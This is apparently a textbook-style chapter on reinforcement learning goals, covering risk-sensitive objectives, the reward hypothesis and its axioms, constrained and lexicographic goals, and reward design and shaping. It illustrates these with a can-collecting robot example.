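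Storing exact distributions soon becomes impractical, because the number of possible totals can grow exponentially with the number of steps. One common solution divides the distribution into N equally likely slices and keeps the middle value of each. With five slices, the next reward from searching on a low battery becomes −3, −3, 2, 2, 2. This example is exact, but in general each step adds some error. For tasks with H steps and no discounting, Marthe and colleagues prove that the error in the distribution is at most H²Δ/2N, where Δ is the difference between the largest and smallest possible rewards. They define the error as the average distance probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. In a 70-step test with coin-flip rewards and 1,000 slices, their bound was about twice the actual error.

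It might seem that an agent with the whole distribution could find the best policy for any measure of risk. Marthe and colleagues prove that it cannot do so by working backwards, even with exact distributions. A measure must pass two tests for that to work:

- Independence: if one return is better than another, mixing each with the same third possibility, in the same proportion, must not reverse the preference.
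- Translation: adding the same amount to both returns must not reverse the preference either.

The variance penalty violates independence. A certain total of 2 scores 2 and a certain total of 1 scores 1, but changing an even chance of 1 or 1 to an even chance of 1 or 2 lowers the score from 1 to 0.75. Independence matters because an agent working backwards chooses an action in one state without considering what it will do in the others.

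Suppose an owner cares only about the chance of collecting at least two cans. This measure fails the test of translation. A gamble that gives two cans half the time is better than one certain can if the agent has none so far, but worse if it already has one. The agent therefore needs to know how many cans it has to choose well.

Among measures that change smoothly with the distribution, the only ones that pass both tests are the ordinary average and the exponential utilities, or measures that rank returns in the same way:

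U(G) = (1/λ) log E[exp(λG)]

Here λ measures attitude to risk and is unrelated to the λ-return. A negative λ means avoiding risk, a positive λ means seeking it, and U approaches the average as λ goes to 0. With λ at −1, the next reward from searching on a low battery is worth −2.09, compared with 0 for recharging. Because exp(λ(x + y)) = exp(λx) × exp(λy), rewards already received multiply the exponential term for every option by the same factor, so they cannot change which option is best. For the same reason, no exponential utility would make the agent in the variance example choose the opposite of its first reward.

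The average and the exponential utilities have their own exact recursions, so distributional methods do not add to the goals an agent can optimize exactly by recursion. Marthe and colleagues conclude that these methods have other benefits, such as more stable learning with neural networks. Distributional methods can also estimate the risk of a given policy, with a known bound on the error.

Discounting narrows the set further because it shrinks later rewards, so the same exponential utility no longer applies at every step. An agent can still work backwards if it uses a different λ at each step, but its best policy may then depend on how much time has passed as well as on the state.

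For other goals, the missing information has to be added to the state. In the variance example, the agent needs to remember its first reward. It also needs a target total c, because the owner's score equals the average of G − 3(G − c)² when c is the average return, and any other c gives a lower figure. For a fixed c, this average is an ordinary expected value of a final payoff, so the agent can work backwards. With c = 1 and a first reward of 0, choosing 1 gives 1 and choosing 0 gives −3. With a first reward of 1, choosing 0 gives 1 and choosing 1 gives −1. The agent therefore chooses the opposite of its first reward and scores 1. It has to repeat the calculation for other values of c to be sure that nothing does better. Marthe and colleagues describe a similar method that adds the total reward so far to the state, which requires much more computation because that total can take any value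 in a continuous range.

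## When a goal can be written as a reward

One method of finding the best policy fails under the variance penalty. The reward hypothesis concerns an earlier step, expressing the goal as rewards. It is the claim that for any goal, some choice of rewards can express it. Such rewards may still be hard to find, or an agent may be unable to learn from them.

In "Reward is enough" (2021), Sutton, David Silver, Satinder Singh and Doina Precup proposed a more ambitious thesis, that intelligence and all its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximization of reward. On this view, a robot rewarded only for collecting cans would, in a rich enough world, need to see, remember, plan and work out where people leave their drinks. The reward hypothesis does not imply this, since an agent can pursue a perfectly stated goal stupidly. Bowling and colleagues point out that the hypothesis implies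 that solving reinforcement learning would be sufficient for building AI only if one also accepts John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. The main rebuttal to the 2021 paper came from Peter Vamplew and colleagues in 2022. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) reports that Vamplew and colleagues argued that a single number is insufficient both for developing general AI and for aligning it, and that agents need several rewards at once. If that argument is right, it also casts doubt on the reward hypothesis.

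### Goals as preferences

Testing the hypothesis requires a definition of goals that does not already mention reward. Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a set of preferences over histories, which are the possible sequences of an agent's observations and actions. Because chance affects which history occurs, the preferences must also rank probability distributions over histories, such as an even chance of a good day or a bad one. The goal does not depend on the environment, which only limits the histories the agent can bring about.

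Preferences over histories then give preferences over policies. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some number of steps onwards, it produces a distribution of histories that is at least as good. Bowling and colleagues compare total rewards in the same way and let the discount vary from step to step, so that one definition covers episodic, discounted and average-reward tasks. For instance, a policy with a higher average reward must have a higher total reward from some step onwards. The hypothesis can then be stated precisely as the claim that, for any such preferences, some reward and discount rank all policies in the same order as the preferences do.

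In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave four axioms for rational preferences under uncertainty. Suppose the can-collecting robot may have a good day with 20 cans, a middling day with 12, or a bad day with none. The axioms then make these demands on its owner:

- Completeness: the owner can compare any two options. The owner may find 12 cans from the kitchen exactly as good as 12 from the lobby, but may not have no view.
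- Transitivity: an owner who prefers a good day to a middling one, and a middling day to a bad one, also prefers a good day to a bad one.
- Independence: an owner who prefers a good day to a middling one also prefers a 30 per cent chance of a good day to a 30 per cent chance of a middling one, if the other 70 per cent is a bad day in both cases.
- Continuity: there is some probability at which a gamble between a good day and a bad day is exactly as attractive as a middling day for certain.

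Continuity lets us assign numbers to outcomes. Suppose the bad day has a utility of 0 and the good day has a utility of 1. If the owner is indifferent between a middling day and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of a good day and a 30 per cent chance of a bad one, the middling day has a utility of 0.7. Independence then ensures that average utility ranks every gamble correctly. An even chance of a good or bad day has an average utility of 0.5, so it is worse than a middling day. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function of this kind.

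The scale is arbitrary, and utilities of 0, 7 and 10 would work just as well. Abel and Ho (2026) conclude in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that a reward of 7 means nothing by itself. They compare rewards to the words and grammar of a language, and preferences to the meaning of its sentences.

### From four axioms to five

Once every history has a utility, a reward follows at once. After each step, the agent receives the change in utility:

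r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

Here h is the history so far, t is the latest step (an observation and an action), and h·t is the history with that step added. When the agent adds up these rewards, everything cancels except the utility of the whole history. Four axioms alone therefore make the hypothesis trivially true, but they allow the reward for a step to depend on everything that came before it.

Suppose a recycler accepts cans only in full trays of six, and the robot's owner values a history by the number of full trays. The sixth can earns a reward of 1 and the first five earn nothing, although the robot does and sees the same thing each time, so the robot or an observer has to keep count. Some goals would require remembering the entire history, which no agent or observer with limited memory could do. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) note in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*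 that the best action could then also depend on the agent's entire past.

For the reward to depend only on the latest step, the preferences must satisfy a fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. Let A and B be any two distributions over histories, and let t·A be A with the step t placed in front. For each step t there must be a number γ(t), between 0 and 1, such that the owner is indifferent between two gambles for every A and B:

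- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise B
- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise A

If γ(t) is 1, both gambles are even. The owner gets either a good day or a bad one, with an extra wait before one of them. Under the axiom, the owner must not care which day the wait delays. If γ(t) is 0.9, the probabilities are about 0.53 and 0.47, so the owner accepts a delay to the good day in return for being about 5 percentage points more likely to get it.

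Setting the utilities of the two gambles equal and multiplying by 1 + γ(t) gives a simpler form:

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)]

Placing the same step in front of two histories may change the difference in value between them only by shrinking it by a fixed factor. The tray example violates this condition. Four cans and five cans are equally good, since neither fills a tray. Adding one can in front of each makes them five and six, and six is better because it fills a tray. The difference rises from 0 to 1, and multiplying 0 by a fixed factor cannot give 1.

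The theorem is now one line away. Let A be a single history h and B the empty history, whose utility is 0, and write r(t) for the utility of the step t alone. Then

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are a reward function r and a discount function γ for which this equation holds and the expected value of u ranks distributions as the preferences do. This is the same recursion as for returns, but here it comes from the structure of the preferences. The preferences determine the discount and, up to scale, the rewards. For example, if the owner thinks two cans in a row are worth 1.9 times as much as one, the discount on that step must be 0.9. Bowling and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds r and γ by querying for comparisons of this kind.

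The result builds on earlier work. Pitis's 2019 derivation of a variable discount added three axioms to the original four. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh then used a single extra axiom, memorylessness, under which the past makes no difference to which of two futures is better. Memorylessness produces the same equation with any positive multiplier in place of γ(t), and Bowling and colleagues show that it is equivalent to their fifth axiom if γ(t) is allowed to exceed 1. A stricter axiom, additivity, makes every multiplier equal to 1, which gives a plain sum of rewards. Bowling and colleagues added a version for agents that receive only observations, with a single axiom covering all the usual kinds of return.

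### Tasks for a world with two states

Two years before the theorem, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, found tasks that no reward based only on the current state and action could express. They described a task by listing the policies that the designer would accept. To express the task, a reward had to give every acceptable policy a higher value than every other policy.

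One of their tasks has two states and two actions, and the agent must choose a different action in each state. Suppose the robot travels back and forth between the kitchen and the office, and can take the corridor or the courtyard in each direction. The owner wants it to look for cans on both routes, so it should go by one and return by the other. Which route it takes first does not matter.

Under any reward for single trips, a policy's value is the sum of one part that depends on the outward route and one that depends on the return route. Write v(corridor, courtyard) for the value of going out by the corridor and back by the courtyard. Then

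v(corridor, courtyard) + v(courtyard, corridor) = v(corridor, corridor) + v(courtyard, courtyard)

because both sides contain each route once in each direction. The two acceptable policies on the left therefore cannot both be better than the two unacceptable ones on the right. A task such as "always move in the same direction" on a grid fails for a similar reason. Bowling and colleagues trace the failure to the fifth axiom, since the better way back depends on the way out.

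It is hard to say how often a task has no suitable reward. Abel, Dabney and colleagues devised a method that finds a suitable reward for a given task or proves that none exists, in a time that grows manageably with the size of the problem. They ran it on random tasks in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no suitable reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became more varied. So the failures aren't limited to contrived cases. But a random set of policies is a poor model of what a person would want, so the experiments don't show how often a designer would face the problem.

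Their other example involves a state that the agent never reaches. The robot starts in the left-hand room, and the only acceptable policy keeps it there forever but would take action 1 if the robot were in the right-hand room. Another policy also keeps the robot in the left-hand room but would take action 2 in the right-hand one. The two policies produce the same experience, so they receive the same total under every reward.

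This task breaks the assumption that policies matter only through the histories they produce, but none of the five axioms. A designer might care how a robot would behave on a staircase it is not supposed to visit, but usually because it might end up there anyway. If there is any chance of that, the two policies produce different histories and a reward can distinguish them. I therefore think the route task is the more serious of the two.

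Bowling and colleagues also object to describing goals as lists of policies, because a goal that already specifies what to do in every state leaves the agent nothing to work out. The two approaches differ in whether one reward works across environments. Abel, Dabney and colleagues prove that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them, so the designer needs to know which environment the agent will be in. Preferences over histories are defined without reference to the environment, so a goal that satisfies the five axioms has one reward that works in every environment.

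### Goals with limits

Many practical goals require maximizing one quantity while keeping another within a limit. In a constrained MDP, the agent maximizes the expected total of a base reward while keeping the expected total of a second reward above some level. Csaba Szepesvári showed in 2020 that it is generally impossible to turn such a problem into an ordinary MDP by combining the rewards into one.

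Bowling and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an agent that makes two choices, each left (L) or right (R). The sequences LL and RL each give a base reward of 1 and a second reward of −1, while RR gives a base reward of 0 and a second reward of 1. The second reward must average at least 0.

| Option | Average base reward | Average second reward | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: an even chance of RL or RR | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |
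| B: LL for certain | 1 | −1 | No |
| An even chance of A or RR | 0.25 | 0.5 | Yes |
| An even chance of B or RR | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |

A is better than B because B breaks the limit. But when each is mixed half and half with RR, both mixtures are within the limit, and the one containing B is better because it has the higher base reward. This reversal violates independence. It happens because the limit applies to an average, so adding RR offsets the harm in B, while A already met the limit without it.

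The best policy here is to toss a coin between LL and RR, which earns a base reward of 0.5 and just meets the limit. No single reward can make the coin toss better than both LL and RR, because its value is always halfway between theirs. Suppose the designer adds half the second reward to the base reward. LL, RR and the coin toss are then all worth 0.5. An agent maximizing this combined reward might toss the coin, but it might equally choose LL every time and break the limit.

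Hamidi and Deacon argue that the goals of living things often have this form. An animal has to gather food while keeping its risk of death below some limit, and its best policy may be to forage only half the time. They concede that having several needs does not alone refute the reward hypothesis, because one can combine hunger, thirst and temperature into a single measure of distress. The difficulty comes from treating a need as a threshold to meet rather than a quantity to trade off against others.

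Bowling and colleagues reply that constrained goals violate sequential consistency, a principle they propose. Under this principle, the right way to continue from a history does not depend on alternative pasts that never came about. Suppose the coin has landed and the agent is about to choose LL. With a constrained goal, this is acceptable only because the agent would have chosen RR if the coin had landed the other way. Independence implies sequential consistency, but a person could reject independence and still find sequential consistency hard to give up.

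### Outcomes without an exchange rate

An autonomous taxi should be safe, punctual and energy-efficient. Combining these aims into a single reward requires an exchange rate between them, such as the robot's rate of three cans to one rescue. If the owner has such rates and will stand by them, the hypothesis can accommodate conflicts between the aims. But if someone holds that no number of cans could make up for an injury, there is no such rate between the two, which is a problem for the hypothesis.

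*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) expresses this as an axiom called "safety first". Under this axiom, there is an outcome so bad that any chance of it makes an option worse than every option without it. These preferences violate continuity, because no gamble that includes that outcome is exactly as good as a safe option.

A large penalty cannot reproduce them. Suppose the designer sets a reward of −1,000,000 for injuring someone, and a search has a one-in-ten-million chance of causing an injury. The expected penalty is 0.1, less than the 2 units of reward from searching, so the robot searches. The same happens with any finite penalty if the probability of injury is small enough.

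Melvin Hausner showed in the 1950s what remains when one drops continuity and keeps the other three axioms. Each option has a list of utilities, and one compares the lists as a dictionary orders words. The first number decides, and later ones matter only when all the earlier ones are equal. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman extend this to sequences of events:

u(e·τ) = r(e) + Γ(e)u(τ)

Here e is an event and τ is the sequence that follows it. The reward r(e) is now a list of numbers, and the discount Γ(e) is a matrix whose zeros prevent lower priorities from affecting higher ones. If there is one infinitely bad outcome, two numbers are enough: the probability of staying safe and the expected reward. Unlike the best policies for constrained goals, the best policies for such goals keep many of the convenient properties of ordinary ones.

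The drawback is that cans then matter only when the robot is choosing between options that are exactly equally safe. If searching is more dangerous than waiting by one chance in a billion, the robot will never search. Few owners would accept that, which suggests that many people who call safety infinitely important actually give it a very large but finite weight relative to other goals.

Completeness raises a different problem, because an owner may have no ranking between two outcomes. The philosopher Ruth Chang gives the virtues of justice and mercy as an example, and Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan add a walk on the beach and eating breakfast. Having no ranking differs from indifference. A person who was indifferent between the walk and the breakfast would choose the breakfast if it came with slightly better coffee, but a person who cannot compare them may still be no closer to a decision.

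Hamidi and Deacon find the same thing in evolution. Grass and grasshoppers each persist in their own way, and no single scale ranks one above the other. This is a good reason to doubt that evolution as a whole maximizes a reward, but evolution is not an agent choosing between grass and grasshoppers. An agent that has to choose will do one thing or the other. A designer can write a reward that produces either choice, but the reward then contains a ranking that the designer never made.

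### Saving the hypothesis, and at what cost

One reply to these counterexamples is to enlarge the state. If the state includes which route the robot took to the office, the route task can be written as a reward of 1 for returning by the other route. For the recycler's trays, the state needs to add only the number of cans in the current tray, from 0 to 5. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) enlarges the state systematically by adding a number called the stock, which keeps track of the rewards so far. An agent can then pursue goals such as keeping its total reward within a given range.

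Adding memory gives the agent more states to learn about, in the worst case one for every history, and someone must know in advance what the agent needs to remember. Memory repairs only failures of the fifth axiom. Bowling and colleagues count the variance penalty as one of these failures, but it also violates independence.

The reward can also depend on what the designer sees. Bowling and colleagues call a goal subjective if the agent can compute the reward from its own observations, and objective if the preferences concern the designer's observations. The owner may watch the tray fill up and send the robot a reward for the sixth can, even if the robot cannot count. The theorem then applies to the designer's preferences. To keep the usual interface, Bowling and colleagues have the designer discount the reward before sending it, so the agent still receives a single number.

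This arrangement lets the hypothesis cover more goals but makes the agent's task harder. For a robot that cannot count, the same can earns 1 at some times and 0 at others, for no reason the robot can detect. If the best policy depends on the count, the robot cannot follow that policy, however well the reward is designed. The designer also has to be there to observe, or has to build something that observes instead.

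The remaining reply is that a goal that breaks the axioms is irrational. The best-known test case comes from the economist Maurice Allais. Many people would take $1 million for certain over a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. The same people often prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. No utilities fit both choices, because the first implies that 0.11 u(1) is greater than 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0) and the second implies that it is smaller.

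Some people change one of their answers when they see this, and others stand by both because they value certainty. Bowling and colleagues respond to such findings by separating a person's goal from their behaviour, since people can have coherent goals and still choose badly. This explains mistakes, but not a person who has thought it over and still wants the certain million. Calling that person's goal irrational protects the hypothesis by narrowing what counts as a goal, but the original claim was about everything people mean by the word.

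Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan call the reward hypothesis the third dogma of reinforcement learning, though they think it barely counts as one, because Sutton presented it as a hypothesis and it has led to much of the field's best work. They would abandon the other two dogmas but keep this one, while paying attention to the conditions it depends on. Anyone who writes a reward that depends only on the latest step is assuming that the goal satisfies all five axioms, and should check whether it does.

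### Other languages for goals

Researchers have proposed many other ways to state a goal. Subramani and colleagues compared 17 of them and proved, for each of the 289 ordered pairs, whether one can express every ranking of policies that the other can, in every finite environment. They considered only policies that depend on the current state alone. They also kept the discount constant, so their results don't directly cover the variable discounts in the five-axiom theorem.

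Linear temporal logic builds statements about a whole trajectory from words such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until". A policy's score is the probability that the statement comes true. If the statement is "the robot never enters the stairwell", a policy that enters with a probability of one in a million at each step scores 0, because it will almost certainly enter eventually, while a policy that never enters scores 1. A discounted reward cannot make this distinction, because a tiny change in the policy changes its value only slightly. But a statement in the logic is either true or false, so if nothing is random, every policy scores 0 or 1, and the logic cannot rank three policies that collect 10, 20 and 30 cans.

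Reward machines add a small memory to the reward. The machine has a finite number of states, moves between them as events occur, and uses a different reward function for each move. A machine with six states handles the trays. Reward machines can express everything that ordinary rewards can, but they cannot express the stairwell goal, for the same reason that a discounted reward cannot. Average reward can express goals of that kind, but nothing temporary affects it.

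Another language for stating goals applies a function to a policy's expected return. For example, the function might be 1 if the expected return is at least 0.5, and 0 otherwise. If the return is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the goal is then to succeed at least half the time, with no credit for doing better. Scoring individual trajectories and averaging the scores can't express this goal, because if success scores higher than failure, succeeding more often raises the average.

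Goals can also refer to how often the agent makes each transition. For a policy π, the discounted visit frequency is

m(s, a, s′) = Σₜ γᵗ Pr{Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a, Sₜ₊₁ = s′}

An ordinary expected return is a weighted sum of these frequencies, with the rewards as weights. A more general goal can be any function of them, such as a cap on one frequency or a bonus for visiting all states equally often. Subramani and colleagues prove that such goals are exactly as expressive as those that apply any function to the expected totals of several separate rewards. The equivalence may require a separate reward for every possible transition, which means 12 rewards for a robot with two states and three actions, and millions for a larger problem.

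Even this language cannot express the task with the unreached room, because the two policies have identical visit frequencies. A function that scores policies directly can express that task, but such functions cannot express some of the dictionary-style rankings. Shuwa Miura found that a vector reward with a minimum set for each component can express more tasks than a single reward, but still not all of them.

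Subramani and colleagues conclude that no language they studied is both highly expressive and easy to optimize with current methods. Five of the languages can each express a ranking that the other four cannot: temporal logic, reward machines, average reward, functions of the expected return, and rewards with a bonus or penalty for how the agent spreads its choices. The proofs cover only what each language can express. The researchers suspect that the most expressive languages are impractical, but they did not study how hard it is to find good policies.

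In their 2026 survey, Abel and Ho treat the choice of language as this kind of trade-off. They consider average reward, constrained goals and risk-sensitive goals more expressive than ordinary reward, but not distributional methods, since the agent usually still maximizes the mean. They also include a newer proposal to write goals as short programs that produce rewards. These programs can express conditions about time and combine simple goals into complex ones. Ordinary reward still has the large advantage that dynamic programming handles it easily.

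The last of the five languages shows how much can depend on the reading of a single axiom. Many algorithms add a bonus for keeping the agent's choices random, usually the entropy

H(π) = −Σₐ π(a) log π(a)

which is 0 if the agent always picks the same action and about 0.69 if it picks evenly between two. An agent with this bonus prefers tossing a coin between two equally good actions to taking either for certain. Independence seems to forbid that, since a mixture of two equally good options should be exactly as good as each of them. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) removes the conflict by applying independence only to chance in the environment and not to the agent's own coin tosses. On that reading, the bonus can follow from axioms about the agent's preferences. On the wider reading, the same bonus violates them.

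## How a designer turns an intention into a reward

Even when some reward can express a goal, the designer still has to find it. That choice matters a great deal because the designer controls so little else. For the can-collecting robot, the office and the battery fix the dynamics, and the designer usually reuses a general learning rule from other tasks. Ivanov (2019), in *Modern Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, notes that the deep Q-network could play any of 57 Atari games with the same network and settings. The designer therefore conveys the goal to the agent mainly through one number per step. Ivanov counts this among the weakest points of reinforcement learning, since for many human goals it is far from obvious what the number should be.

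### The price of a rescue

Suppose the robot's owner can choose the penalty for a rescue, c, which has been 3 so far, and leaves everything else alone. With γ at 0.9, a robot that searches when its battery is high and recharges when it is low has values of 16.949 for the high state and 15.254 for the low one. Searching once on a low battery and then returning to this policy is worth

1.2 − 0.4c + 0.9 × (0.6 × 15.254 + 0.4 × 16.949) = 15.539 − 0.4c

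Recharging is worth 15.254, so searching is better whenever c is below about 0.71.

Raising the penalty for a rescue from 0.7 to 0.8 cans changes the robot's behavior enough that it never needs a rescue. At 0.7 it always searches, so it spends a third of its steps with a low battery, when four in ten searches end in a rescue. That amounts to a rescue about once every 7.5 steps. The robot also collects 1.73 cans per step instead of 1.67, which is one extra can for every two rescues. Raising the penalty further, from 0.8 to 300, doesn't change its behavior, because it already avoids every rescue.

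The threshold also depends on the discount. Repeating the calculation for other values of γ above 5/9 gives

c = 3(1 − 0.8γ) / (1 + 0.2γ)

At γ = 0.99 this is 0.52. If the owner sets the penalty at 0.6, the robot therefore recharges when γ is 0.99 but keeps needing rescue when γ is 0.9.

### Rewarding the result

In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto advise designers to use the reward to communicate what they want, not how to achieve it. A chess program should earn its reward for winning, not for taking pieces, because it might otherwise learn to take pieces and lose the game. Sutton and Barto would put knowledge about how to play into the agent's initial policy or initial value estimates instead.

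A designer can follow this advice and still leave out part of what they want. A maze robot that earns 1 for escaping, without discounting, gets the same return however long it takes. The usual remedy is a reward of −1 for every step, so that escaping in ten steps returns −10 and escaping in ten thousand returns −10,000. This also helps the robot explore if its value estimates start at 0, because the estimate for each move it tries soon falls below the estimates for moves it has not tried.

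Following the advice can make learning slow, because rewards for results are often sparse, meaning zero at nearly every step. Suppose the only can in a building lies beyond ten junctions with four exits each, and any wrong turn sends the robot back to the start. A robot that chooses at random succeeds about once in 4¹⁰ (about a million) attempts. Until then every return is 0, so the robot can't learn from experience which turns are better. A dense reward, which varies from step to step, lets it start learning much sooner.

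In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models*, Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra (2026) trained agents on five simulated tasks using the simulator's raw observations and a reward only for success. The agents failed on all but the easiest task.

Yu, Wu and Ke (2025), in *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control*, trace the difficulty to using the reward both to define the goal and to guide the learner towards it. They instead use pass–fail tests to define the goal and numerical measurements to guide learning. Their program learns to combine the measurements so that trajectories closer to passing the tests get higher scores. On a standard set of simulated control tasks, their method matched or beat handcrafted rewards.

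### Changes that leave the best policy alone

Most designers keep a single reward and add hints to speed up learning. The hints should not change which policy is best, but only some changes to a reward meet this condition.

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number keeps the policies in the same order. If cans are worth 10 and rescues −30, for example, every return is multiplied by ten. Adding a constant, as explained earlier, also preserves the order in continuing tasks, but it can change the best policy in episodic ones. That change can be useful. In the version of the maze that pays 1 for escaping, subtracting 1 from every reward gives −1 for each earlier step and 0 for the last, so the robot now gets a higher return by escaping sooner.

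A more flexible method is potential-based shaping, from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a whole trajectory, the additions to the return are

[γΦ(S₁) − Φ(S₀)] + γ[γΦ(S₂) − Φ(S₁)] + γ²[γΦ(S₃) − Φ(S₂)] + …

The term γΦ(S₁) in the first bracket cancels −γΦ(S₁) from the second, γ²Φ(S₂) cancels in the same way, and so on. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(S_T) − Φ(S₀) is left. If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term goes to 0 as T grows. The return from a state s therefore changes by exactly −Φ(s) under every policy, so the best policies stay best and nearly best ones stay nearly best. In an episodic task, the potential of the terminal state must be 0, or the agent could gain or lose by ending the episode.

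Ng and colleagues also proved that an added reward without this form changes the best policy in at least one environment. Adding a constant c to every reward in a continuing task is safe because it has the required form, with every state given the potential −c/(1 − γ).

The robot shows the difference between shaping and an ordinary bonus. Suppose the owner wants to encourage it to keep its battery charged, and compares a bonus of 5 for every step that ends with a high battery with a potential of 5 for the high state and 0 for the low one:

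| Change in battery | Added by the bonus | Added by the potential |
|---|---|---|
| High to high | 5 | −0.5 |
| High to low | 0 | −5 |
| Low to high | 5 | 4.5 |
| Low to low | 0 | 0 |

With the bonus, a robot that starts with a full battery and waits forever has a return of 6/(1 − 0.9) = 60, compared with 58.5 for searching and recharging, so it sits still to protect its battery. With the potential, searching and recharging remains the best policy. Recharging a low battery gives an immediate reward of 4.5, compared with 1 for waiting, so even an agent that considered only the next reward would recharge.

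The same mistake has occurred in real experiments. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes a 1998 report by Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm, who trained a simulated cyclist. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. With an undiscounted potential, the penalty for riding away on one half of each circle would have cancelled the reward for riding towards the goal on the other half.

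The ideal potential is the optimal value function v\*. Shaping with it makes every state's optimal value 0, so the best action is the one with the highest expected next reward. A designer who knew v\* would not need a learner, but a rough estimate of it can still help. For a grid in which four moves in five go as intended, Ng and colleagues estimated the number of steps left as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, and used minus that number as the potential. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) "bootstrap" the shaping by using the agent's own current value estimates as the potential, so the designer doesn't have to supply an estimate.

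Wiewiora (2011) proved that, for several algorithms, shaping with a potential has the same effect on learning as starting the action values at that potential. Such shaping is therefore a way to follow Sutton and Barto's advice to put prior knowledge into the initial values. However, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* observes that most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler bonuses that, unlike potential-based shaping, could change the best policy.

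### How designers work in practice

For *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox and colleagues asked researchers how they had chosen their rewards for driving. All eight teams that described their process had used trial and error, adjusting the reward until the car drove satisfactorily. Only one of the ten papers in the study thoroughly described its reward, discount, time step and conditions for ending an episode.

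Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, found the same habit in a survey of 24 experts, 92 per cent of whom had designed their latest reward by trial and error. They then watched 30 people trained in reinforcement learning as they designed a reward for a task on a small grid, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry unless it ate on the last step, it can eat only when it is not thirsty, and it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 at each step. It should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. Participants chose four reward values, one for each combination of hunger and thirst, as well as a learning algorithm and its settings.

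A reward of 1 for every step without hunger expresses this goal exactly, and all the available algorithms could learn from it. Still, 97 per cent of participants added hints. Fifty-three per cent submitted a reward whose best policy failed the task for some positions of the food and water.

One participant in Booth and colleagues' study thought it best for the agent to be neither hungry nor thirsty and worst to be both, and set those rewards at 1 and −1. The participant set the reward at 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, and −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry. Each number is reasonable as a rating of a single moment, but an agent that stays at the water collects 0.3 again and again, and the best policy under this reward is to drink forever. The study found that 83 per cent of participants had ranked the states by how good they were, while only 30 per cent mentioned that rewards accumulate.

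Participants also fitted their rewards to one particular learner. Among 22 who had tried several rewards and ended with one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better with some standard algorithm. In separate simulations, Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents trained on them did the task. The rankings for γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 correlated at only 0.07, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. These figures come from one artificial task and hour-long sessions, so they may not match the error rate of professionals with months to test a system. Still, the participants had difficulty with accumulation even in a task this small.

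Later studies have looked for ways to help designers. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) describes an experiment on the same task, in which 11 practitioners chose between ready-made rewards on behalf of somebody else. It compares the choices they made with and without seeing a score for how well each reward matched that person's preferences.

### Rewards written by language models

Language models can now do much of the trial and error in designing a reward. In a method called Eureka, a model reads a description of the task and writes several rewards as short programs. A standard algorithm trains a policy on each, and the model revises the most successful reward using statistics from training. In one run, where a robot arm had to press a button, the best of the eight initial rewards led to 89 per cent success and the worst to none. The simulator, learning algorithm and task were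 the same for all eight.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which describes that run, compares six such methods on 21 simulated robot tasks. According to its introduction, rewards from these systems typically far surpass human-written ones. The researchers tested 30 possible improvements to the methods, many taken from published systems and others their own. Only four clearly helped, and most of those were simple, such as summarizing the feedback to the model. The researchers then combined a few simple choices into two new methods, which ranked first and second overall. Some high-scoring policies still produced movements that people judged unnatural.

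Formally, these systems search for the reward R that maximizes

E[F(A(R))]

where A(R) is the policy that the learning algorithm produces from R, and F is the designer's own measure of success. Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto introduced this distinction between reward and success in 2009. The best reward for training a given learner need not be the measure the designer cares about.

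The search can also succeed without recovering the rewards that human experts wrote. On ten robot-arm tasks, the model's rewards moved slightly further from the experts' over five rounds of revision, even as the policies improved. Closeness to the experts' rewards had almost no correlation with success (−0.08). The distance measure ignores differences due to potential-based shaping, so shaping alone does not explain the gap between the model's rewards and the experts'.

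### Rewards inferred from people

A designer who cannot write down a reward may still be able to demonstrate the task. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward under which the demonstrator's behaviour would be best, or nearly so. But many rewards always fit. A reward of 0 everywhere fits any behaviour, since it makes all policies equally good. A reward that fits will also still fit after positive scaling or shaping.

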